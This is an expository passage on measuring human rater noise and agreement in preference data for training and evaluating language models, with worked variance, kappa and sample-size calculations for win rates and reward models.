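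It also helps if everyone repeats the same items. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of how people want robots to act in social situations, all participants repeated the same 20 scenarios, so nobody looked more consistent just because they had easier questions. A team can also include reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

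Keeping a record of which rater gave each score costs nothing, and it can show that a lot of the apparent scatter comes from differences between raters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of visual quality, one rater's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. Some raters gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, while others did so up to 81%.

In a long project, some of these checks should continue after the pilot. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, 10–20% of raters' questions came from a shared pool. Most batches also included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries. A change in how often raters preferred one source would have shown that their standards were drifting, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

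### Splitting the variance

A rating can differ from the overall average for four reasons. The item may be better or worse than most. The rater may be harsh or generous in general. The rater may react unusually to this item, as a lawyer who cares strongly about citations would react to the rental contract answer. The same rater might also have given a different score on another day. Statisticians call the corresponding parts of the variance the item, rater, rater-by-item and repeat-answer components.

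A team can calculate all four by comparing pairs of ratings. If two numbers come independently from the same distribution, half their average squared difference equals its variance. The table applies this to an invented pilot with a 10-point scale.

| Ratings to compare | Half the average squared difference | Components included |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater, same item, two occasions | 0.6 | Repeat-answer |
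| Different raters, same item | 2.0 | Rater, rater-by-item, repeat-answer |
| Same rater, different items | 3.5 | Item, rater-by-item, repeat-answer |
| Different raters, different items | 4.0 | All four |

The item component is 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0, and the rater component is 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5. The repeat-answer component is 0.6, so the rater-by-item component is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. The between-item variance is therefore 2.0, and the within-item variance, which is the sum of the other three components, is also 2.0.

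Without repeat answers, the team would know only that the rater-by-item and repeat-answer components add up to 1.5. It couldn't tell whether raters had stable but different tastes or changed their answers to the same item. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same problem in a simulated example where three people each score 120 written requests once. The item component is 0.871 and the rater component is 0.145, but the remaining 0.391 can't be divided between the other two components.

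Kishore's tutorial explains generalizability theory, the standard framework for this kind of analysis. The tutorial estimates the variance components with a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that works even when some ratings are missing, so it is useful in a pilot where some raters don't finish.

### From accuracy to agreement

The same analysis works for comparisons if the team records a preference for model A as 0 and a preference for model B as 1. The squared difference between two labels is then 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so the table's middle column becomes half the disagreement rate.

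Two raters can agree because both match the target function or because both miss it. If each has a flip rate of e and their errors are independent, the probability of agreement is

(1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Two quick raters, with e = 0.35, agree 54.5% of the time. That is only slightly above the 50% expected from coin tosses, even though each rater is right 65% of the time. Two careful raters, with e = 0.20, agree 68% of the time.

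Using the formula in reverse, to estimate accuracy from agreement, is risky because groups with different accuracy can agree equally often. Suppose quick raters match the panel 80% of the time on three-quarters of the items, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where a confident tone misleads them. Their overall accuracy is still 65%, but they now agree with one another 68% of the time, as often as the careful raters do.

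This is why the pilot needs the panel's answers. If raters match the panel 65% of the time and agree with one another about 54.5% of the time, their errors are probably close to independent. If they agree much more often, they are making the same mistakes.

### What agreement statistics measure

Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, is easy to understand but depends on how many answers there are and how common each one is. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

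kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, where 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance and 1 means they agree perfectly. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing answers and rating scales.

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.428. Kappa was higher on law and regulation (0.503) than on the arts (0.348).

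The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels, but the limit could be higher. If every expert had an 83% chance of giving the more popular answer on each pair, two experts would agree 71.4% of the time. A model that always gave the more popular answer would then match a single expert 83% of the time. The limit is 71.4% only if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others.

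Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked the same 200 pairs of materials. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but because one person accepted everything, chance alone would produce the same level of agreement, so kappa was zero.

A single agreement score also doesn't show what people disagree about. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators comparing answers reached an alpha of 0.47, which is moderate agreement. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Clearer instructions about ties might have prevented much of the disagreement.

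For ratings, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items. In the invented pilot, it is 2.0 / 4.0, or 0.50. If the team cares only about the order of the items and the same raters score all of them, differences in the raters' overall harshness don't matter, and the ICC becomes 2.0 / 3.5, or 0.57. A published ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless you know which version the researchers used.

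The ICC also depends heavily on the items. If the outputs became more alike and the item component fell from 2.0 to 0.5, the first version would drop from 0.50 to 0.20 even if the raters didn't change. A similar drop probably occurred in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which measured readers' judgements of short stories. In earlier work with stories of very mixed quality, the average of several readers' scores had an ICC of 0.60. When seven readers compared stories from closely matched models, the corresponding figure for five readers was about 0.27. The switch from scores to comparisons may also have lowered the figure.

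None of these statistics can detect a bias that all raters share. Kishore simulated such a bias by making AI raters favour long responses. The usual checks against human scores looked excellent, and the bias appeared only when Kishore tested whether the gap between AI and human scores grew with response length. The same test works for groups of people if the team has the panel's answers for comparison.

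### Agreement in well-known training data

Developers of the early RLHF models published some agreement rates, and people still often cite them.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared the judgements of OpenAI's paid raters with those of its researchers. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, measured agreement within two groups of raters, one of which supplied no training data. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared researchers' judgements with crowdworkers' on about 320 examples.

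| Project | People compared | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Raters with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% ± 4 |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Raters with one another | 72% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Raters who supplied training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Other raters | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |

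If errors were independent and equally likely on every item, 72% agreement would imply a flip rate of about 17%. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic's 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers would imply a flip rate of 37% for the crowdworkers if the researchers never made mistakes, or about 24% for both groups if they were equally unreliable.

Anthropic's lower agreement may partly reflect how it chose its raters and how hard its examples were. OpenAI screened its raters for agreement with its researchers, whereas Anthropic chose people for the quality of their writing. Anthropic's researchers also suspected that their 320 examples were unusually hard, because their reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, did worse on them than on the rest of the test data. The reward model still agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which suggests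 that some of the crowdworkers' disagreement was random noise that partly cancels out in training.

An even earlier project asked people to choose between four outputs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with their raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. With four options, chance agreement is 25%, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table. The gap shows that the raters applied a different standard from the researchers, which could not have been found by measuring agreement among the raters alone.

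### When experts disagree

Experts don't necessarily agree any better. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scales, each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm.

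The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on which quality was being rated. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC to between 0.22 and 0.56. Their scores differed more for responses about suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of 0.60 points, than for responses about ADHD, with 0.46.

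The largest gap was in the scores for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly the chatbot acknowledged its limits. One psychiatrist gave an average of 3.8 and another 2.1. The stricter one gave 92% of the responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

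Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists have coherent but incompatible views of good care, and that averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds. The interviews support this for boundaries, where a psychiatrist who gives the same score to hundreds of responses is scoring consistently. But each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so it's impossible to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from stable differences in judgement and how much from scores that would have changed on another day.

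Some of the statistics also make the disagreement look worse than it is. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the researchers interpret as structured disagreement worse than chance. But a constant gap between strict and lenient raters is enough to make alpha negative. If three raters each gave every response a single score, but each used a different one, alpha would be about −0.5. When one rater gives nearly everything a 2, there is also very little variation between items for an ICC to measure.

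The researchers doubt that more discussion would help, since it might produce conformity instead of independent judgement. On boundaries, though, whoever is responsible for the chatbot can decide whether it must remind users that it is an AI, a question that more ratings can't settle. Raters can then record whether the reminder is there.

### Asking the same person twice

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, then judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of these pairs. They did so in 73.9% of pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, the difference between these two rates could be due to chance.

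If people have a usual answer to each question and sometimes depart from it at random, 68% consistency means they depart from it about 20% of the time. The true rate could be lower, because people could also call the answers "about the same", and switching to that option probably counted as a change. Even so, it would be unreasonable to expect two people to agree much more often than one person agrees with themselves.

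One person's ratings can vary widely when there is little to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the exchange, a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. They were looking specifically for large changes in score, so this case is not typical.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their own choice is misreported to them. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness". Fifty people recruited online each made 20 comparisons between chatbot responses. After some of the choices, the next page showed the selected response by itself and asked for a reason. On four of these pages per person, the software secretly showed the rejected response instead. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% undetected.

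In 21% of the swaps, people justified the choice with details from the response they had rejected. One participant praised a factually wrong answer as "specific and accurate" after choosing the other one. In another 34.5%, people gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen but didn't mention the swap. In 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to match to either response.

The experiment is good evidence that written reasons are a weak check on a label, because people can sincerely explain a choice they didn't make. It is much weaker evidence that the original choices were unstable, because nobody made the same comparison twice. Wu leaves that test to future work. Participants couldn't see the two responses side by side when they gave their reasons, so some may have forgotten which was which. Others may have noticed the swap and said nothing. In ordinary data collection, the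 software records each choice immediately and nobody swaps it.

Wu's participants also agreed with the labels for these pairs in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time. That is close to the 54.5% expected from two of the running example's quick raters, but the disagreement could come from different standards as well as carelessness. Wu separately corrupted labels on purpose, which tests how well reward models tolerate errors, not how often people make them.

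### Error or a real difference?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret this variation. The traditional approach assumes that each item has one correct label, treats disagreement as error and takes a majority vote. The summarisation project gives this approach some support, since taking the most common of three raters' labels increased agreement with the project's researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can reveal mistakes, but it can also put pressure on the person in the minority.

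*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that much disagreement reflects real ambiguity or differences in values, and that a single consensus label erases it. The paper cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely due to errors such as carelessness or misunderstood instructions. Disagreement can also arise without error or a lasting difference in values, because a careful person might choose differently on a close call from one day to the next.

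The short-story study shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Its seven readers agreed on their overall preference 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. The researchers nevertheless believe that the readers had real and different tastes, noting that most readers' overall preferences closely matched their answers on at least one specific quality, such as engagement. But readers gave all these answers together, and someone who chose a favourite on a whim might well favour it on the other questions too. The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven readers agreed, but this is only weak evidence because seven people tossing coins would agree on about one pair in 60.

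Asking the same people the same questions again helps show whether there are lasting differences between them. If two people agree with each other about as often as one person agrees with their own earlier answers, there is little sign of such differences. If people agree with themselves 80% of the time but with each other 60% of the time, some lasting differences must exist. Teams that simply remove dissenters never find out whether the disagreement reflected such differences. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* dropped one of six annotators, who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. That person may have been careless, or may have been the only one with a particular point of view.

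A stable difference can still be a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator without medical knowledge who labels a true statement about vitamin D false every time. This person would look perfectly reliable if asked the question repeatedly. So would someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the team meant "informative".

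Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, suggest a more useful test, which is whether raters still disagree when they have more context, expertise or time. Any disagreement this removes came from a flaw in the procedure, and the rest reflects differences in opinion. In the rental contract example, giving every rater the contract should settle whether the cited clause exists, but they may still disagree about how blunt the answer should be.

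*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. It recovered the true labels better than traditional methods in synthetic data, where the researchers knew the true labels. With real raters, nobody knows the true labels, and the model could still treat the answers of someone whose views are unusual for their group as noise.

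### Choosing what counts as noise

The dispute is easier to manage once a team has chosen its target function, because that choice determines which components to keep. The table applies four possible targets to the invented pilot.

| Target function | Components that count as noise | Noise variance of one rating |
|---|---|---|
| One particular person's usual score | Repeat-answer | 0.6 |
| The average score in the population the raters come from | Rater, rater-by-item, repeat-answer | 2.0 |
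| The order of the items, when the same raters score all of them | Rater-by-item, repeat-answer | 1.5 |
| The spread of opinion in that population | Repeat-answer | 0.6 |

A company estimating average public opinion and a researcher studying how opinions differ could use the same ratings. The rater and rater-by-item components, which make up 1.4 of the variance, would be noise for the company to average out but the main result for the researcher.

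The choice also matters for a small panel. If three lawyers score an answer and the target is their own average opinion, only their day-to-day wavering counts as noise, and the variance of their average is 0.6 / 3, or 0.2. If they stand in for lawyers in general, the variance is 2.0 / 3, or 0.67, because three other lawyers might have been harsher or cared about different things. Kishore makes the same distinction for AI raters. In the simulated data, the reliability of scores from three models rises from 0.93 to 0.98 if the researcher is interested only in those three models. Both figures are correct, but the higher one doesn't support claims about any other model.

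## Calculating how many answers are needed

A team can run a pilot to measure how much answers vary and how often they differ from the panel's. It can then calculate how many answers to buy and whether quick or careful ones are better value.

### The count for an average

Suppose for now that every answer matches the panel. The team draws n items at random, gets one answer on each and takes the average. If single answers have variance σ², the average of n independent answers has variance σ²/n, and its typical error (the standard error) is σ/√n. For large n, about 95% of such averages fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Statisticians write this multiplier as z, and it rises to 2.58 for 99% confidence. Setting zσ/√n equal to ε, the largest error the team will accept, and solving for n gives

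n = z²σ² / ε²

For a comparison recorded as 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the two models tie, so a team that doesn't know the win rate in advance can safely use that value. In the running example, the margin is 2 percentage points, which requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 2,401 comparisons. A margin of 1 point would require four times as many, 9,604.

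The same formula works for ratings. In the previous section's invented pilot, scores from different raters on different items had a variance of 4.0. Estimating the average score to within 0.2 points would take about 384 ratings, each by a new rater on a new item.

### What random flips cost

Real raters sometimes disagree with the panel. If they do so with flip rate e, and their errors favour neither model, then the share of answers that prefer model B is

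observed share = e + (1 − 2e) × p

This is how a true win rate of 60% became 53% among the quick raters and 56% among the careful ones. The team can reverse the distortion by subtracting e from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2e, but the division also magnifies the random error. For quick raters 1 − 2e is 0.3, so an error of 1 point in the observed share becomes 3.3 points in the win rate. To know the win rate to within 2 points, the team has to measure the observed share to within 0.6. The count depends on the square of the margin, so flips multiply it by about

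1 / (1 − 2e)²

when the models are nearly tied. The multiplier is 11.1 for quick raters and 2.8 for careful ones. Instead of 2,401 perfect comparisons, the team needs about 26,678 quick answers or 6,669 careful ones.

When one model is clearly better, flips cost relatively more. If the panel preferred B on 90% of items, 864 perfect comparisons would be enough, because the variance p(1 − p) falls to 0.09. Quick raters would still split 62 to 38, close to the point of greatest variance, and the team would need 25,141 of their answers, 29 times as many. The exact formula shows why:

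n = (z² / ε²) × [p(1 − p) + e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)²]

The first term in the brackets comes from which items the team draws, and the second comes from the raters' errors. For quick raters and tied models, the terms are 0.25 and 2.53, so errors account for 91% of the count. For careful raters, errors account for 64%. Asking several people about the same item can reduce only the second term.

### Quick or careful answers

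The value of an answer is proportional to (1 − 2e)², which is 0.09 for a quick answer and 0.36 for a careful one, so a careful answer is worth four quick ones. Careful answers are better value in this plan because each answer needs its own item, which costs $1 to prepare. Including the item, a careful answer costs $6 and a quick one $2, which is three times as much for four times the value. Without the preparation cost, a careful answer would cost five times as much as a quick one, and the team should buy quick ones.

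| | Quick | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Answers for a 2-point margin | 26,678 | 6,669 |
| Cost of answers alone | $26,678 | $33,347 |
| Cost including items | $53,356 | $40,017 |

Only the careful plan fits the $50,000 budget. Spending the whole budget on quick answers would give a margin of 2.07 points, compared with 1.79 for careful answers. The two kinds of answer would be equally good value if an item cost 33 cents.

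The general rule is to choose the kind of answer with the lowest value of

(answer cost + item cost) / (1 − 2e)²

Suppose a vendor offers a third kind of answer for $2. Including the cost of the item, each answer costs $3, half as much as a careful answer. It is therefore the better purchase if its (1 − 2e)² is more than half of 0.36, which requires matching the panel more than 71% of the time. By the same rule, better instructions are most valuable when raters' match rates are low. Raising a rater's match rate from 55% to 60% makes each answer worth four times as much, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds only 27%.

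### Deciding time and reading time

The drift-diffusion model from the section on costs allows the same calculation for a rater's time. In that model a rater gathers evidence at speed v until it reaches a threshold a, and 1 − 2e works out as tanh(av). If the team pays by the hour, the cost of reaching a given precision is proportional to

(reading time + deciding time) / tanh²(av)

The table uses an evidence speed of 0.5, as before.

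| Threshold (a) | Accuracy | Deciding time | Relative cost, no reading | Relative cost, 2 units of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 4.1 | 37.4 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 4.3 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.05 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.43 | 6.6 | 9.1 |

If there is nothing to read, many quick answers are worth more than a few considered ones. A rater who thinks for longer still reports only "A" or "B", so much of the extra evidence never reaches the team. Reading time reverses this, because every answer requires the reading to be done again. With 2 units of reading, relying on the quickest answers takes more than four times as much rater time as using a threshold of 2. The best threshold is about 2.3, which gives 91% accuracy.

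Long chatbot answers raise the best threshold further. In the earlier cost estimate, reading took 164 seconds, or 8.2 time units of 20 seconds each. The best threshold is then about 3.2, with 96% accuracy. The calculation assumes that every pair is equally difficult and that raters still read everything when they hurry.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion from an economic theory in which people give a task only as much attention as seems worth the effort. In this model, an attention multiplier β scales the true difference in quality before it enters the Bradley–Terry formula. The information one label carries about that difference is then β²p(1 − p), so a rater who gives half as much attention has to supply about four times as many labels. If β times the true difference is 0.2, raters choose the better output 55% of the time. Xing's lower bound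 implies that any method then needs at least 81 labels to identify the better output with at most a 5% risk of error. With half the attention, the minimum is 324. A simple majority vote would need more labels in both cases.

### Finding out which model is better

Sometimes a team only wants to know which model wins. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard formula for a test that has a 90% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist:

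n ≈ 2.63 / m²

Here m is the distance between the win rate and 50%, so a win rate of 55% takes about 1,051 comparisons. Flips multiply m by 1 − 2e, so they multiply the number of comparisons needed by the same 1/(1 − 2e)². If the panel preferred B on 55% of items, the team would need about 11,675 quick answers or 2,919 careful ones. But the team wouldn't need to know the flip rate to interpret the result, because errors that favour neither model can't move a win rate across 50%.

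Lee applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, excluding ties, the median distance of the win rate from 50% was 32 percentage points, which 26 votes are enough to detect. Six pairs had win rates within 10 points of 50%, and a typical pair in that group needed about 506 votes. So if 200 votes show no difference between two models, that is only weak evidence that they are equally good.

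Lee suggests estimating m from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons, but a pilot that small gives an imprecise estimate. In one of the paper's examples, a 56% win rate in 50 comparisons leads to a plan for 731, but the 95% confidence interval for that win rate runs from 42% to 70%. If the true win rate were 70%, about 66 comparisons would be enough, and if the models were tied, no number would be enough to find a winner. A safer approach is to choose the smallest difference that would matter and plan enough comparisons to detect it.

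The paper also recommends curated prompts for teams with small budgets, on the grounds that they make models easier to tell apart. Win rates did vary less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, than in the Arena. But the median pair of models had a win rate 28.5 percentage points from 50% on MT-Bench and 32.1 points from 50% in the Arena, whereas the recommendation would suggest a larger gap on MT-Bench. The two sets contained different pairs of models, so this comparison is weak evidence for or against the recommendation.

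### From one average to a whole function

A win rate is a single number, but a reward model has to estimate many numbers at once to predict answers on items that nobody has judged.

Suppose a team wants a separate average for each of d types of prompt and divides n answers equally among them. Each average rests on n/d answers, so its squared error is σ² divided by n/d, or

squared error = dσ² / n

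The same result holds approximately when a model predicts each answer as a weighted sum of d features. Noise in the data makes each of the d fitted weights slightly wrong, which adds about σ²/n per weight to the average squared error. Doubling the number of weights therefore doubles the number of answers needed for the same accuracy.

Comparisons need one more step because the team observes choices but wants scores. Liu and colleagues show that if an output's score is a weighted sum of its features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features. The information in one comparison depends on p, the probability of choosing the first output. When the gap between the two scores changes slightly, p changes by p(1 − p) times as much. The variance of the choice is also p(1 − p). Information is the squared slope divided by the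 variance, so it equals p(1 − p), which is largest when the two scores are equal.

A comparison between two equally good outputs therefore contributes 0.25, and one that raters decide the same way 98% of the time contributes about 0.018. Estimating the gap between two scores to within 0.2 takes about 384 comparisons if the true gap is zero, 449 if it is 0.8, and 5,440 if it is 4. Comparisons of close pairs give the most information about the size of a gap, even though their individual labels are the least predictable. When a pair is very unequal, nearly every rater gives the same answer, so the team learns only that the gap is large.

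If most pairs are close, combining these results gives an average squared error of about 4d/n in the predicted gap. Suppose the team will accept a typical error of 0.5, so that a true preference of 69% might come out as 57% or 79%. It then needs 16 comparisons per feature. Liu and colleagues list the number of features that several language models provide:

| Model | Features | Comparisons without extra flips |
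|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (small) | 768 | 12,288 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 196,608 |

If raters also flip answers at random, the same multiplier applies to close pairs. The LLaMA figure would become about 728,000 at the quick raters' flip rate and 182,000 at the careful raters' rate.

Researchers have proved more careful versions of this result. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) summarises a large body of work showing that the usual fitting method recovers the true scores if the data really follow the Bradley–Terry model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, also bound the error, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features. The squared error in predicted gaps, averaged over the n compared pairs, is at most proportional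 to d/(γ²n), where γ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest gap the model allows. Raising that largest gap from 1 to 4 makes this bound about 124 times larger. They also show that no method can improve on the dependence on d/n in the worst case.

Scores can be accurate on the compared pairs and still lead to a poor choice of output. For any number of comparisons, n, Zhu and colleagues can construct a case with four possible outputs in which choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward. This happens because outputs that raters rarely saw can get scores that are far too high by chance. In their example, lowering each score according to its uncertainty makes the loss shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

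Which outputs the team compares also matters. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), drawing on work by Pukdee and colleagues, explains that the number of comparisons needed to rank outputs correctly depends on the gaps between their scores and on how well the comparisons connect them. An estimation error changes the ranking only if it exceeds the gap. If raters compare summaries only with summaries and stories only with stories, and the two kinds share no features, the team can't learn whether a given summary is better than a given story, however many labels it buys.

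### The classical bound for noisy labels

The factor 1/(1 − 2e)² also appears in a 1988 result by Angluin and Laird that doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model. Diochnos (2026) gives a full proof in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. Suppose a team has H candidate rules for deciding which output is better, one of which always agrees with the target function. The team collects labels with flip rate e and keeps the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

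By the same algebra as for win rates, a rule that is wrong on a share R of items will disagree with a share e + (1 − 2e)R of the labels. The perfect rule disagrees with a share e, and a bad rule, meaning one that is wrong on at least a share ε of items, disagrees with at least e + (1 − 2e)ε. Random flips shrink the differences between the rules' disagreement rates but don't change their order. If the team measures every rule's disagreement rate to within (1 − 2e)ε/2, half the minimum difference between the perfect rule and a bad one, it can't choose a bad rule.

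Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives the chance of missing that precision for any one rule. It is at most 2 exp(−nε²(1 − 2e)²/2). Multiplying by H covers the whole list. If the team will accept a total risk of δ, it needs

n = 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²)

With a million rules, a 10% error rate and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives 3,501 perfect labels, 9,725 from careful raters or 38,898 from quick ones. The number of rules matters much less than the flip rate. Going from a million rules to a million million raises the number of perfect labels only to 6,264, because the formula uses the logarithm of H. If d adjustable numbers define each rule and each number can take k values, there are k^d rules. The logarithm is then d × ln k, so the number of labels again grows in proportion to d.

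The bound is cautious. Diochnos notes that Laird later found a better one, in which the count grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

### Why the theory gives no number for large models

Wang and colleagues trained a successful reward model on only 7,118 pairs, although these results, taken literally, would rule out training a reward model from a language model. A model with 7 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. The formula above would therefore require more than 15 trillion perfect labels for a 10% error rate.

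Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are fixed and that only the final layer is fitted, but developers usually adjust the entire network. Counting every parameter would overstate the number of answers needed, because the network has already learned a great deal during pretraining about what makes texts similar or different. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually vary in relatively few directions. If so, the effective d is far smaller than the number of features, but nobody can determine it from the model's specification.

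The guarantees are much weaker without the assumption of a weighted sum. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that when chatbots are ranked, each one may take part in thousands of comparisons. Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models at the time. In reward modelling, however, each output typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model can learn that output's score only by generalising from the features of other outputs.

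Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way approaches the true preferences as data accumulate. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their upper limit on its error shrinks as n to the power of −s/(s + d), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features and s measures how smooth the true reward function is. With s = 2 and only 768 features, halving that limit would take 2 to the power of 385 times as many comparisons. People have trained useful reward models with far fewer, so real reward functions must be much simpler than the theorem allows for.

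More recent theory covers the whole training loop, in which the model keeps producing new outputs for people to compare. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) present a method in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* whose total shortfall from the best possible model after T comparisons grows roughly as √(dT). The average shortfall per comparison therefore falls roughly as √(d/T). They still assume the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and their bound on the shortfall includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has strength 0.1, that factor is about 163,000.

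Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar rate for a fixed set of comparisons if the set adequately covers the relevant outputs. They acknowledge that practitioners often get better results from methods with weaker guarantees. For a large pretrained model, the theory is a reasonable guide to proportions, such as how many times more comparisons a higher flip rate requires. A team has to train on increasing amounts of its own data and measure the improvement to find the actual number it needs.

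### What breaks the calculation

Even the simple count for a win rate can be far off, most often because the flip rate is uncertain. The pilot in the previous section measured the quick raters' match rate to within about 5 points, so their flip rate could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.40, and the number of answers needed anywhere from 15,006 to 60,025. The win rate estimate is uncertain for the same reason. If quick raters prefer B in 53% of their answers, the corrected win rate is 57.5% with the lower flip rate and 65% with the higher one, however many answers the team buys. To keep this error alone below 2 points, the team would need about 970 quick answers on items that the panel had also judged. The error disappears when the models are exactly tied, because an observed share of 50% stays at 50% after correction, whatever the flip rate.

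Diochnos describes a way to estimate the flip rate without a panel. If the list of rules includes a perfect one, that rule's rate of disagreement with the labels is the flip rate, so with enough data the lowest disagreement rate on the list is a good estimate. A reward model isn't guaranteed to be perfect, so if it disagrees with 30% of new labels, some of those disagreements may be the raters' errors and some its own.

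Flips can distort the estimated win rate more when they are concentrated on close pairs. Suppose the panel prefers B on 60% of items, but usually by a narrow margin, while A's wins are obvious. Quick raters might then have a flip rate of 0.45 where B is better and 0.20 where A is better. Their average flip rate is still 0.35, so the pilot's overall figure is the same. But only 41% of their answers will prefer B (0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.20), and the standard correction then gives B an estimated win rate of 20% instead of 60%. The team can detect this problem in a pilot by calculating separate flip rates for the items where the panel preferred each model.

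For training, it matters less that flips are more common on close pairs, because the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for this. The classical result is also fairly robust. Diochnos shows that the team needs no extra labels even if an adversary can access a random share e of them and choose which of those to flip. That guarantee still requires the list to contain a perfect rule.

A small bias towards one model is enough to spoil an estimate, because the correction for flips magnifies it. Suppose the models are tied, but raters slightly favour B's answers because they are longer, so 52% of their choices go to B. The correction raises this to 53.3% at the careful raters' flip rate and 56.7% at the quick raters' rate. Both errors exceed the team's 2-point margin.

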